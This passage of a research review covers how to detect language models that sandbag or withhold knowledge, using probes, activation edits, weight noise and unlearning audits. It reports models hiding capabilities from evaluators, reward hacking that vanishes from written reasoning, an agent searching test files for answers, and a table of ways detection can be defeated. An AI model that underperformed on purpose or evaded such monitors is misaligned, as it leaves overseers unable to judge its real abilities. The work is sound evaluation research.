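| Password lock with circuit breaking | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding circuit breaking, the edit worked in 28 of 33 runs on the first set, with a median recovery of 96%, and in 25 runs on the second set, with a median of 82%. Editing a different layer would have worked in the three runs that failed only on the second set.

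### The window between intention and answer

Tan and colleagues explain these results with a causal model of the forward pass. Early layers respond to a missing password or an evaluation notice by moving the activations along the sandbagging axis. They call this a write. A later layer then combines the position on the axis with everything else in the activations and settles on an answer, which they call the commitment. They compare the axis to a sticky note on an exam paper. The model writes "sandbag" on the note, and later reads the note and writes a wrong answer on the page. Erasing the note helps only if nobody rewrites it and the answer isn't yet on the page. A single edit at layer ℓ should therefore work when

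last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commitment.

The researchers found the writes by measuring how far each layer moved the activations along the axis. They looked for the commitment by comparing questions on the rest of their activations. Once a model's answers are fixed, questions that will get the same letter should lie closer together than questions that will get different ones. The researchers took the layer where this clustering increased most sharply as the first commitment.

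In one password-locked Llama model, the writes peaked at layer 15 and the commitment came near layer 22. Editing any one layer from 11 to 19 restored the withheld answer. In a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, the writes continued to layer 26, past the estimated commitment near layer 24. Editing one layer recovered only 44% of the gap, but editing all the candidate layers together recovered 95%. In one password-locked Mistral model, editing all the candidate layers recovered only 16%. That model seems to have written the intention and settled the answer gradually, over the same fifteen layers.

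The evidence is better for the write half of this account than for the commitment half. Across the 33 runs, the layer with the largest write predicted the layer where editing worked best, with a correlation of 0.84. The estimated commitment was much less reliable, since 13 of the 28 successful models could still be unlocked at a later layer, according to the paper's list of runs. In three Mistral models, the only layers that worked came 11 or 12 layers after the estimated commitment. Either the clustering measures something other than a final decision, or these models can still change an answer after committing to it.

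### Where to place a probe

If the causal model is roughly right, intent probes and answer probes belong at different depths. An intent probe should come after the last write, and it may still work near the output because the note can remain after the model has used it. An answer probe should come before the commitment, since later activations may mainly reflect the wrong answer. This fits Mallen and colleagues' results on their quirky models, where probes on middle layers gave the correct answer and some probes on later layers reproduced Bob's mistakes.

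In the auditing game, the blue team relied mostly on deception probes at the final layer because, according to Taylor and colleagues, it feared the red team had fine-tuned only the last few layers. That choice was sensible for an intent probe but would probably have been poor for an answer probe.

The best layer to edit varies by model. In the successful runs of Tan and colleagues, it ranged from layer 10 to layer 30, in networks with 28 or 32 layers. They did not test answer probes, so the advice to place one before the commitment is an inference from where the edits worked.

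A successful edit at layer 13 also doesn't mean that the correct answer was already there, since the later layers may have computed it only after the edit. If a sandbagging model skips the calculation, an answer probe would find nothing, yet the model might answer correctly once someone reset its position on the axis. An intervention can therefore reveal an ability that text, logits and probes all miss.

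### What the edit needs to work

To find the axis, an evaluator needs examples of the model answering honestly, and a real sandbagger may not provide any. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited five layers at once in eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered 94–101% of the gap. They varied the number of examples in two of the models, where two honest and two locked examples were enough to recover 97% of the gap. Edits along random directions had almost no effect.

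The topic of the examples made little difference. An axis fitted on school science also restored withheld answers about hazardous biology, so an evaluator could collect honest behaviour on harmless questions and use it on dangerous ones. Axes transferred much less well between different sources of underperformance. An axis from a model following an instruction to answer wrongly recovered about 0% of the gap in a password-locked model. Even between two separately trained password locks, an axis recovered only 48–76%.

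The size of the edit matters too. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the locked position on the axis was −28 and the honest position was +68. Moving the model gradually from one to the other had little effect until about 61% of the way along, near +31, where accuracy rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, only 29% of the way, recovered about a third of the gap on average, but results varied widely between runs. Le and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers, who steered by adding a fixed amount of a direction to the activations, reported that the method fails on locked models.

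Most of these tests were multiple choice. On programming tasks, the edit recovered 92–105% of the gap in three models specialised for code, but 39% in a general model, whose normal programming also got worse. Scoring only the answer letter can hide such damage. In a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, the edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when measured by the logits of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was only 35%.

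### Models with rerouted activations

In the circuit-broken models of Tan and colleagues, each middle layer rewrites all the activations when the password is missing, so the effect of resetting one coordinate doesn't last. A different intervention fully restored the withheld answers in both these models and the ordinary password-locked ones. As a model processed the password, the researchers saved its keys and values, which are vectors that each attention layer stores and uses when processing later tokens. They then inserted these vectors while the model processed a question without the password.

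This intervention adds little for an evaluator who has the password, because the researchers prove that inserting the saved vectors is mathematically the same as typing the password into the prompt. More usefully, they found that a wrong password worked just as well if it had the same format, a word and a number between vertical bars. Without the bars, recovery fell to 60–70%. By the same proof, typing a wrong password in that format into the prompt should also unlock the model, so an evaluator with access only to the text could unlock it by guessing the format.

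### Adding random noise

Tice and colleagues proposed a test that adds random noise to a model's weights and requires neither honest examples nor a specific direction in the model's activations. A sandbagging model has both the underlying ability and some mechanism that turns good answers into bad ones. Noise can damage either, and if it damages the mechanism first, the model's score rises. An honest model has no such mechanism, so noise should normally lower its score.

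Researchers added noise at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This improvement ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models told to underperform, and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models answering honestly. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to push the ratio a little above 1 even when the noise has no benefit.

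Their most interesting case was Mistral Large, which underperformed because of a developer's note. Two noisy versions of the model scored 100% on 30 mathematics problems, up from about 67%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. This was very unlikely to be luck, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts. But the underperformance was fragile. When the researchers deleted a short phrase about the answers being monitored, the model returned to full performance without noise.

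Noise had much weaker effects in later tests. Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, and scores often rose even when the models had their passwords. Le and colleagues used noise on their eleven password-locked models and recovered only 0–3% of the gap. The post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025) calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in a test modelled on password-locked models.

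Tice and colleagues had reported ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models. Using a ratio may explain part of the disagreement. If noise raises a model's score from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5, but if its true level is 50%, noise has recovered only a sixth of the gap. Noise also seems to disrupt an instruction in the prompt more easily than behavior trained into the weights. A large rise is worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against concealed capability if the model may have been trained to underperform.

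### Building the edit from correct answers

An evaluator who has an answer key but no honest examples can use the method in *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026). For each of a few questions in the key, the evaluator sets target logits that put the correct letter first. The evaluator then searches for one vector that moves the logits of all the questions towards their targets when added to the activations at a single layer. The resulting activations replace the honest ones in the edit described above. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on new questions across six locked models rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions gave 88%, and the honest models scored 92%.

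Because the researchers build this edit from correct answers, the edit itself could supply the answers. If they build it from one labelled question whose answer is B, the easiest way to produce that answer is to make B more likely on every question. In a password-locked Qwen model, an edit built from one question made the model give that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions.

Using 40 questions with different correct letters prevents this shortcut, but the edit can still overfit. Forty questions with four options each give 160 target logits, and the vector in the Qwen model has 3,584 numbers, so it can easily fit accidental features of those questions. The version that matched the targets exactly scored 92% on the labelled questions and 61% on new ones. A version limited to the five directions with the strongest effect on the logits scored 84% on the labelled questions and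 85% on new ones. This second result is good evidence of existing ability, since copying answers from the labelled questions would not produce it. An evaluator could also apply the procedure to an honest but weaker model. If that model improved as much, the edit would be teaching the task.

The vectors that worked were nearly perpendicular to the sandbagging axis (median cosine 0.05). They also worked in two models where the honest examples had failed at every layer, with accuracies of 72% and 82% compared with at most 3%. An edit can therefore restore correct answers without reversing whatever suppressed them. The sandbagging axis thus seems more like one of several ways to change a model's answers than the one place where the model stores its intention.

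### A model that misses medical hazards

Researchers had created the suppression in all of these models. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in models that nobody had trained or told to underperform. The researchers gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, and the model's replies flagged 65 of those (45.1%). A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

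The researchers then tried to correct the missed cases. They switched off medical concepts in a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through named concepts. In Qwen, they amplified hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder and pushed activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
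|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features amplified (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push towards detected hazards, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random push, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Push towards detected hazards, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

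Among the hazards, only the strong push clearly did more good than harm, and it left 76% of the misses uncorrected. These counts also leave out the harmless cases, so they don't measure false alarms. A model that recommended urgent care to everybody would correct every miss and lose no detections.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it does not act on, but their evidence for such a large gap is weak. They calculate the gap by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUC, which is a different kind of measure. Their program also counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care". A better program raised the measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%. Twenty-one of the hazards concerned privacy, where a good reply might not recommend urgent care.

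Much of the probe's success may also come from wording that is weak evidence of whether the model understands the danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised whether a doctor or a patient wrote each case would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe already reached an AUC of 0.96 at the first layer, where the activations still mostly reflect individual words.

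### What a failed edit shows

The failure in the triage study could therefore mean either that there was little hidden ability to restore or that the edits were wrong. The push towards detected hazards came from comparing different patients, so it partly reflects how obvious their symptoms were. The sandbagging axis comes from comparing the same questions in two conditions, which removes such differences. The strong push worked better than the weak one, which is consistent with a threshold like the one in the locked models, but the study can't establish that the model had one.

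Editing one layer of the locked models, which certainly had the ability, failed in 5 of the 33 runs without circuit breaking and in 20 of all 48. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding an ability, and that the edit would never improve an honest model. A failed edit would lower that chance to about 4% if hidden abilities resemble those in the 33 runs, or 9% if they resemble those in all 48. If the developer had used circuit breaking, the chance would stay at 20%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers had honest examples from the same model.

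An edit's failure to restore a withheld answer is more informative if the evaluator has first told the model to underperform and checked that the edit restores its score. This check would catch a badly chosen layer or an edit that is too weak, but it would not show that the edit works on underperformance learned in training, since an axis fitted to one kind of sandbagging often fails on another.

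## Refused, censored and removed knowledge in released models

In the last three sections, researchers deliberately made nearly all the models underperform. Released models also withhold answers, usually because their developers trained them to refuse certain requests or avoid certain subjects.

A readout gap means less after a refusal than after a wrong answer. If a model picks the wrong letter on a virology question, it may not know the right one, and a readout gap would be surprising. A refusal contains no letter, so the text gives no information about which option is correct. Any probe that beats chance will then produce a gap, which is not evidence of sandbagging. The evaluator needs to find out what the model would have said if it had answered, which could be the right answer, a guess or a confident mistake.

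Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and refuses the other 40. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45 to 85. It would score 75 if it did equally well on the refused questions, but those are probably the most sensitive ones and may not be equally difficult. When the test measures a dangerous ability, the cautious choice is to count every refusal as a correct answer. Narrowing the range requires another readout or a way to get the model to answer.

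### Predicting the answers behind refusals

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a probe could predict what a model would say if it stopped refusing. They used three open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and asked for numbers that such models often decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or their rate of substance abuse. They asked similar questions about countries, political figures and invented names. They then lifted the refusals and recorded the number each model gave.

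They then ran each model on the words "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation or country, with no mention of IQ or drugs, and saved the activations at the last token. A linear regression on these activations predicted the numbers the model had given in its answers. For occupations, the probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly made predictions that correlated with its answers at around 0.7, and a few exceeded 0.9. At 0.7, a probe accounts for about half of the variation in the answers. Probes on the two smaller models did worse, though many still reached about 0.6. On average, results were best for countries.

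The labels in this experiment are the models' own outputs. Many of the quantities have no reliable true value, and Shrivastava and Holtzman don't endorse any of the numbers. If a model's IQ figures for occupations were all made up, a probe that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of 1 without detecting any knowledge. Unlike the answer probes discussed so far, this probe estimates what the model would output, and an evaluator would still have to check that against an answer key.

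The probe may also be estimating the numbers itself rather than reading them from the model. Activations for "surgeon" probably reflect pay, schooling and other facts about the job. A regression could combine these features to estimate the model's answer even if the model computes that answer only when asked. A regression on published facts about each occupation would be a useful baseline for checking this. Predictions usually improved when the activations came from prompts that asked the question. Under one of the two methods of lifting refusals, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. The model therefore seems to compute some of the answer in response to the question. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test data.

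#### Probes from before refusal training

Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the activations and answers of the same models' base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. They then applied these probes unchanged to the chat versions. For many questions about occupations and countries, the probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. They often failed for political figures and invented names, where probes trained on the chat models were frequently poor too.

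Where a probe trained on the base model also worked on the chat model, refusal training must have left the relevant part of the activations largely intact. Developers normally have the base model, so they could use it to train a probe without first getting the chat model to answer anything.

The researchers also tested whether the probed values matched the models' choices in a different task. For each attribute they sampled 15,000 pairs, such as two occupations, and asked which ranked higher, again after lifting the refusals. They converted the choices into one score s per occupation with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

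P(i chosen over j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

For IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the scores from the models' comparisons. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the models actively use the information. The result is stronger evidence that the models answer consistently than that they use the information, because if a model's numerical answers agree with its comparisons, anything that predicts the numbers will also predict the comparisons.

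### Censored models that sometimes tell the truth

A trained-in restriction can make a model refuse, deflect or state falsehoods. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models from Chinese developers, which often respond in these ways when asked about subjects such as Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The main tests used two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion that also processes images.

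Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 machine-written questions on 12 sensitive topics. They sampled five answers to each from the larger Qwen model and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the tests. To establish what a good answer should contain, they collected more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had a different model verify them. For a question about the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen Square, for example, the facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man.

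The larger Qwen model refused in only 6% of its replies but contradicted at least one listed fact in 37%. The average reply mentioned 45% of the facts. Asked the same question more than once, the model denied in one reply that Uyghur cultural traditions had suffered and described the restrictions in another. Pooling ten replies and counting a fact as known if they stated it more often than they contradicted it raised the share from 45% to 69%. Part of that rise comes from the limited room in a single reply rather than from censorship. GPT-4.1 mini also rose, from 82% to 98%, when its replies were pooled.

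The smaller model gave far fewer of the facts. Ten pooled replies contained 26% of them and contradicted 44%. Fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty, none of which concerned the censored topics, raised the 26% to 73%. The examples could not have taught it the missing facts, so this is better evidence of a withheld capability than any probe result. Changing only the prompt had a similar effect on DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, raising its share of facts from 26% to as much as 92%.

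Reasoning in writing before answering made little difference to the Qwen models' honesty. Such reasoning does help models retrieve stored facts that are hard to recall, so poor recall is a poor explanation for the facts missing from the Qwen models' answers.

#### Models that mark their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They left out replies that were only partly honest and compared several detectors on the rest. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy.

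| Detector | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same Qwen model judges it as another model's reply | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same Qwen model is asked whether its last reply was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When the larger model judged its own reply as if another model had written it, it came within six points of the uncensored judge. The smaller model was 13 points behind, so the larger model better supports the claim that censored models judge themselves nearly as well as an uncensored one. GPT-4.1 mini also had an advantage because the list of facts came from its own answers.

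Changing the question made a large difference. When asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased, the smaller model reported errors in 52% of its truthful replies and 21% of its untruthful ones, which is worse than guessing. An evaluator who tried only this question would conclude that the model could not tell its true statements from its false ones.

The probe was an intent probe trained on 306 pairs of conversations. The replies in each pair were identical, but the user asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. On Qwen3 32B, the probe caught 86% of untruthful replies, slightly more than the model's own classification, but it also flagged 43% of truthful ones. Casademunt and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, so the higher false alarm rate suggests that the threshold did not carry over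 to sensitive subjects. On the smaller model, the probe flagged only 3% of truthful replies and caught 69% of untruthful ones.

These results show that the activations contain information that separates many of the false replies from the true ones. However, a reply that mentioned few facts and scored low for honesty counted as untruthful, apparently even if it contradicted nothing, so some of the detectors' success may come from recognising evasive answers.

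### Why outsiders can see this gap

Anyone who can chat with one of these models can detect the withheld knowledge, because the censorship is inconsistent. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully one time in five. A single reply has an 80% chance of omitting the truth, but the chance that ten independent replies all omit it is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). The evaluator can then ask the model to judge each of the true and false answers collected. Because knowledge missing from one kind of written answer appears in another, the evaluator doesn't need logits or activations to find it.

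Casademunt and colleagues' choice of questions made this easier. They preferred questions that drew false answers, sometimes mixed with true ones, over questions that the models always refused. Repeated sampling would reveal nothing if a model always refused, though they expected the refusals to be easy to remove. Both steps would fail if a model gave the same false answer every time and also judged it correct.

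Censorship is closer than a password lock to what an evaluator might meet in practice, because developers built it into products for their own reasons. It still isn't sandbagging, since the models give false answers on these subjects to ordinary users, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they do so to influence a test.

### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

After unlearning, a wrong answer could mean that the fact is gone or that training has only stopped the model from saying it. Researchers have often used probes to tell which is the case. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked whether probes and other tests can do so, using small models in which it was known whether the fact remained.

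Kaleem trained two models, GPT-2 Small and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the birth cities of 108 invented people, then set out to make them forget 48 of these facts. For comparison, Kaleem trained a copy of each model without those 48 facts and made "suppressed" copies by unlearning the facts with the lower layers frozen. The suppressed copies rarely answered correctly, but their frozen layers produced exactly the same activations as before, so the facts were certainly still there.

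Kaleem scored each test by its AUC for distinguishing the unlearned model from the never-taught one, where 0.5 is chance. Tests of the models' answers barely distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with AUCs of 0.52–0.55. Internal tests did distinguish them, so Kaleem applied the same tests to two established unlearning methods. NPO trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were originally, and RMU pushes the activations for unwanted material in a random direction. The table shows results for Qwen3, but the ranges for relearning in the suppressed models and for log-probability also include GPT-2.

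| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe found little or nothing after NPO and RMU. For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on facts about half of the invented people targeted for unlearning and measured its improvement on the other half. One invented person's birth city does not help predict another's, so a model that had lost the facts should hardly improve. The unlearned models improved more than the model that was never taught the facts, which suggests that their weights still contained something the probe could not detect. A linear probe can therefore work well on knowledge that is only suppressed and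 still miss what NPO and RMU leave in the weights.

The log-probabilities were the only measurement that flagged every unlearned model. The never-taught Qwen model gave the correct birth city an average log-probability of −11.4, or about one in 90,000. After RMU, the average was 7.8 lower than that, which makes the city about 2,400 times less likely, and after NPO it was 23 to 46 lower. This resembles a malingerer's below-chance score, since never having learned a person's birth city would not make a model rate that city especially unlikely. General damage from the training explains part of the drop after NPO, because the log-probability also fell by 10 to 17 for people whom no model had been taught about, but it fell significantly more for the people the models were trained to forget.

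For a released model, nobody outside the developer is likely to have a comparison copy that was never taught the facts. Kaleem's models were also tiny, and the facts they were taught were single words. Kaleem had to relax the limit on damage to the Qwen model before NPO could meet it, so NPO may look worse here than it would on a larger model.

#### Copying activations back into the original

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested more directly whether a model's activations still carry a forgotten fact. They took the activations of an unlearned model at one layer and inserted them into the original model, which still knew the fact. If the original model could still produce the answer, the inserted activations must have carried enough of it. Because the original might supply some of the answer itself, they repeated the test with activations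 from a model that had never learned the fact. The share erased at a layer is

(drop in log-probability with unlearned activations) / (drop with never-taught activations),

limited to values between 0 and 1. They averaged this over the layers, giving more weight to those where the never-taught activations caused a larger drop.

In one case, a model had to unlearn that an invented author wrote historical fiction. Replacing the original model's layer 13 activations with those of a model never taught the fact lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.299 per token. Using the unlearned model's activations instead lowered it by 0.299. By this measure, unlearning had therefore erased 23% of the fact at that layer, and 21% over all the layers. The logit lens gave a figure of 80%. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift activations into a form that the original model's later layers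 can still read but the output matrix cannot read directly.

One unlearning method trains a model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving the fact it is meant to forget. In a model trained this way, an average of 7.6% of the targeted knowledge was erased across 361 questions. The average was 62% for the 21 yes-or-no questions and below 5% for every other type, including names and book titles. For most questions, the model changed its answer but kept nearly all the knowledge behind the old one. These models had only about a billion parameters, and all the facts were about invented authors.

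Other studies have decoded more from the activations, but with weaker controls. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate output matrix for each layer to decode whole answers from its activations. In one example, an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model dated an event to 2004, while the matrix for an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. They trained each matrix on 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget and tested it on the rest. One of their benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so a matrix may have learned about an author from the training questions. Kaleem avoided this problem by testing probes only on people absent from the probes' training data.

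A probe may also detect that a subject was marked for forgetting without recovering any knowledge of it. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that linear probes could still identify which texts a model was supposed to have forgotten after every major unlearning method they tried. That matters for privacy, but the model may no longer retain the texts' contents.

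### Checks on released frontier models

For the most advanced models, the published evidence about sandbagging comes mostly from the text they produce. In the research update that Bloom and Cooney introduced, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 2,700 records of its own tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps) from January to March 2025, covering a wide range of models and tasks. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 score each record three times and used the median score, which flagged 12 records as possible sandbagging. The team read these and judged all 12 to be false alarms, though two of them showed a model that had recognised the test and three contained refusals.

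To check the monitor, the team had made about 100 records of models following instructions to refuse, underperform or notice the test. The monitor caught 84% of the deliberate underperformance. If it did equally well on real cases, finding none in 2,700 records would make a sandbagging rate above about one in 750 unlikely. But the instructions had told the models to leave notes about their strategy, so the 84% applies only to sandbagging that a model documents. The team chose this approach because it thought models of the time might need to reason aloud before sandbagging. The team did not examine logits or activations, so it can't tell whether any of the failed runs contained a withheld answer.

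In one record, a model noticed it was being tested and tried to raise its score. Its task was to connect to a rented computer. After repeated timeouts, the model found the files that simulated the service and searched them for the answer, but did not find it.

By September 2026, the assumption about reasoning aloud was much less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring. It is also better than the previous model at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Because testers instructed Astra to evade detection, the results show that it can do so, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The card's safety overview reports no sandbagging check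 that uses Astra's activations.

Anthropic has published more about internal readings, but those results mainly concern whether a model recognises a test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A model would need this ability to sandbag only in tests, but having it does not show that the model withholds answers.

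Anthropic used several interpretability methods to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result of an experiment that inhibited the representations linked to recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, and other evaluations changed little. The same edit could help detect sandbagging. If it raised a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator would have good reason to distrust the original score. An unchanged score would be less informative, because Anthropic also found that steering reduced what the model said about being tested more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness of it.

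Neither OpenAI's overview nor these findings from Anthropic include a comparison of a frontier model's answers, logits and answer probe on the same dangerous-capability questions. The developers have the access needed for this comparison, which outside evaluators usually lack.

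## How the test can be defeated

A developer with full access to a model could compare its answers, logits and probe results and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the comparison depends on four assumptions. Each assumption can fail by accident, through a developer's choice or through the model's training. The evaluator may then miss a sandbagging model or wrongly flag an honest one.

| Assumption | Accident | Developer's choice | Training | Usual mistake |
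|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes the answer under the test prompt | The test leaves no room for written working | The developer allows less reasoning in tests than in ordinary use | The model learns to skip the calculation in tests | Missed sandbagger |
| Nobody has trained the model against a readout | A penalty reaches a readout by mistake | The developer rewards reassuring readings | The model keeps the behaviour but loses the visible sign of it | Missed sandbagger |
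| The probe works on the test's inputs | The inputs are longer than the probe's training examples | The developer checks the probe only on easy inputs | Later fine-tuning changes the activations | Either |
| An honest baseline exists | The comparison model differs in unrelated ways | The developer shares only the final version | Every available version has the same habit | Either |

### Low scores on every readout

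If a model never starts calculating an answer, there is nothing to decode, even if the model could have calculated it. Its text, logit margin and answer probe can then all do little better than guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge. Agreement among these readouts therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

Even in an honest model, a probe can fail to find the answer at the end of the prompt when the question is hard. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes and forced early answers to track when two models' final answers became readable during their written reasoning. On exam questions that mainly required recall, both methods were highly accurate from the beginning. On harder questions, which needed the written reasoning, the answer became readable only as the reasoning progressed. A low probe score at the end of the prompt is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge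 on a recall question than on a problem with several steps.

An unfamiliar prompt format can also make a model look less capable than it is. When Villuri and colleagues gave the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B the prompt they had written for its base version, the AUC of its margin on the logic questions fell from 0.887 to 0.60. The 4-billion-parameter model was unaffected, at 0.981. A tester who used only that prompt would have badly underestimated the small model, even after fitting a threshold.

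Low scores on all the readouts are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if sandbagging models often skip the calculation. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model is hiding an ability. Suppose every incapable model scores low on all the readouts, and a sandbagger does so only if it skips the calculation. If one sandbagger in ten skips it, low scores on all the readouts reduce the chance of a hidden ability to about 2%. If half skip it, the chance is still 11%, and if nine in ten do, it is 18%.

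Nobody knows how often a model that conceals a capability still works out the answer internally. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues apparently worked out some answers that they didn't use, while the Llama model that Cacioli tested, which answered with the letter "I" almost every time, may not have worked out the answers at all.

An evaluator can make low agreement more informative by letting the model write out its working and by checking that the readouts score well on harmless questions of the same kind. Editing the activations may also make the model do a calculation it had skipped, although editing a single layer never worked on Tan and colleagues' circuit-broken models.

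### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a readout less informative without removing the behaviour it used to reveal. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score without properly doing the task, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

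According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

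To convert these percentages into counts, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently and 89 openly. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have indicated a large improvement.

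Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the decline. But this was one small run, and suspicious features measure only indirectly how often a model cheats. The figures also cover only the text, so they don't show whether a probe would still have detected the silent shortcuts. If so, comparing readouts would have become more useful as the text became less reliable. But the same accident could happen to a probe if a developer included its score in the reward. Models trained against a detector can learn to evade it, as Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*.

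A readout can also become less reliable before anyone can measure the change. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist.

### Probes on longer inputs

A probe can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on long prompts in which the request came before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

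| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

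A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. In an invented example, 200 tokens of a harmful request each score +10, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the average is +1.2 and the probe flags it, but if the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses it.

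Using the highest score avoids this dilution but creates more false alarms on longer prompts, because each extra token is another chance for an error. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger it 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations were too large to fit in the accelerators' memory. Taking the highest average over a short window worked nearly as well without long training examples.

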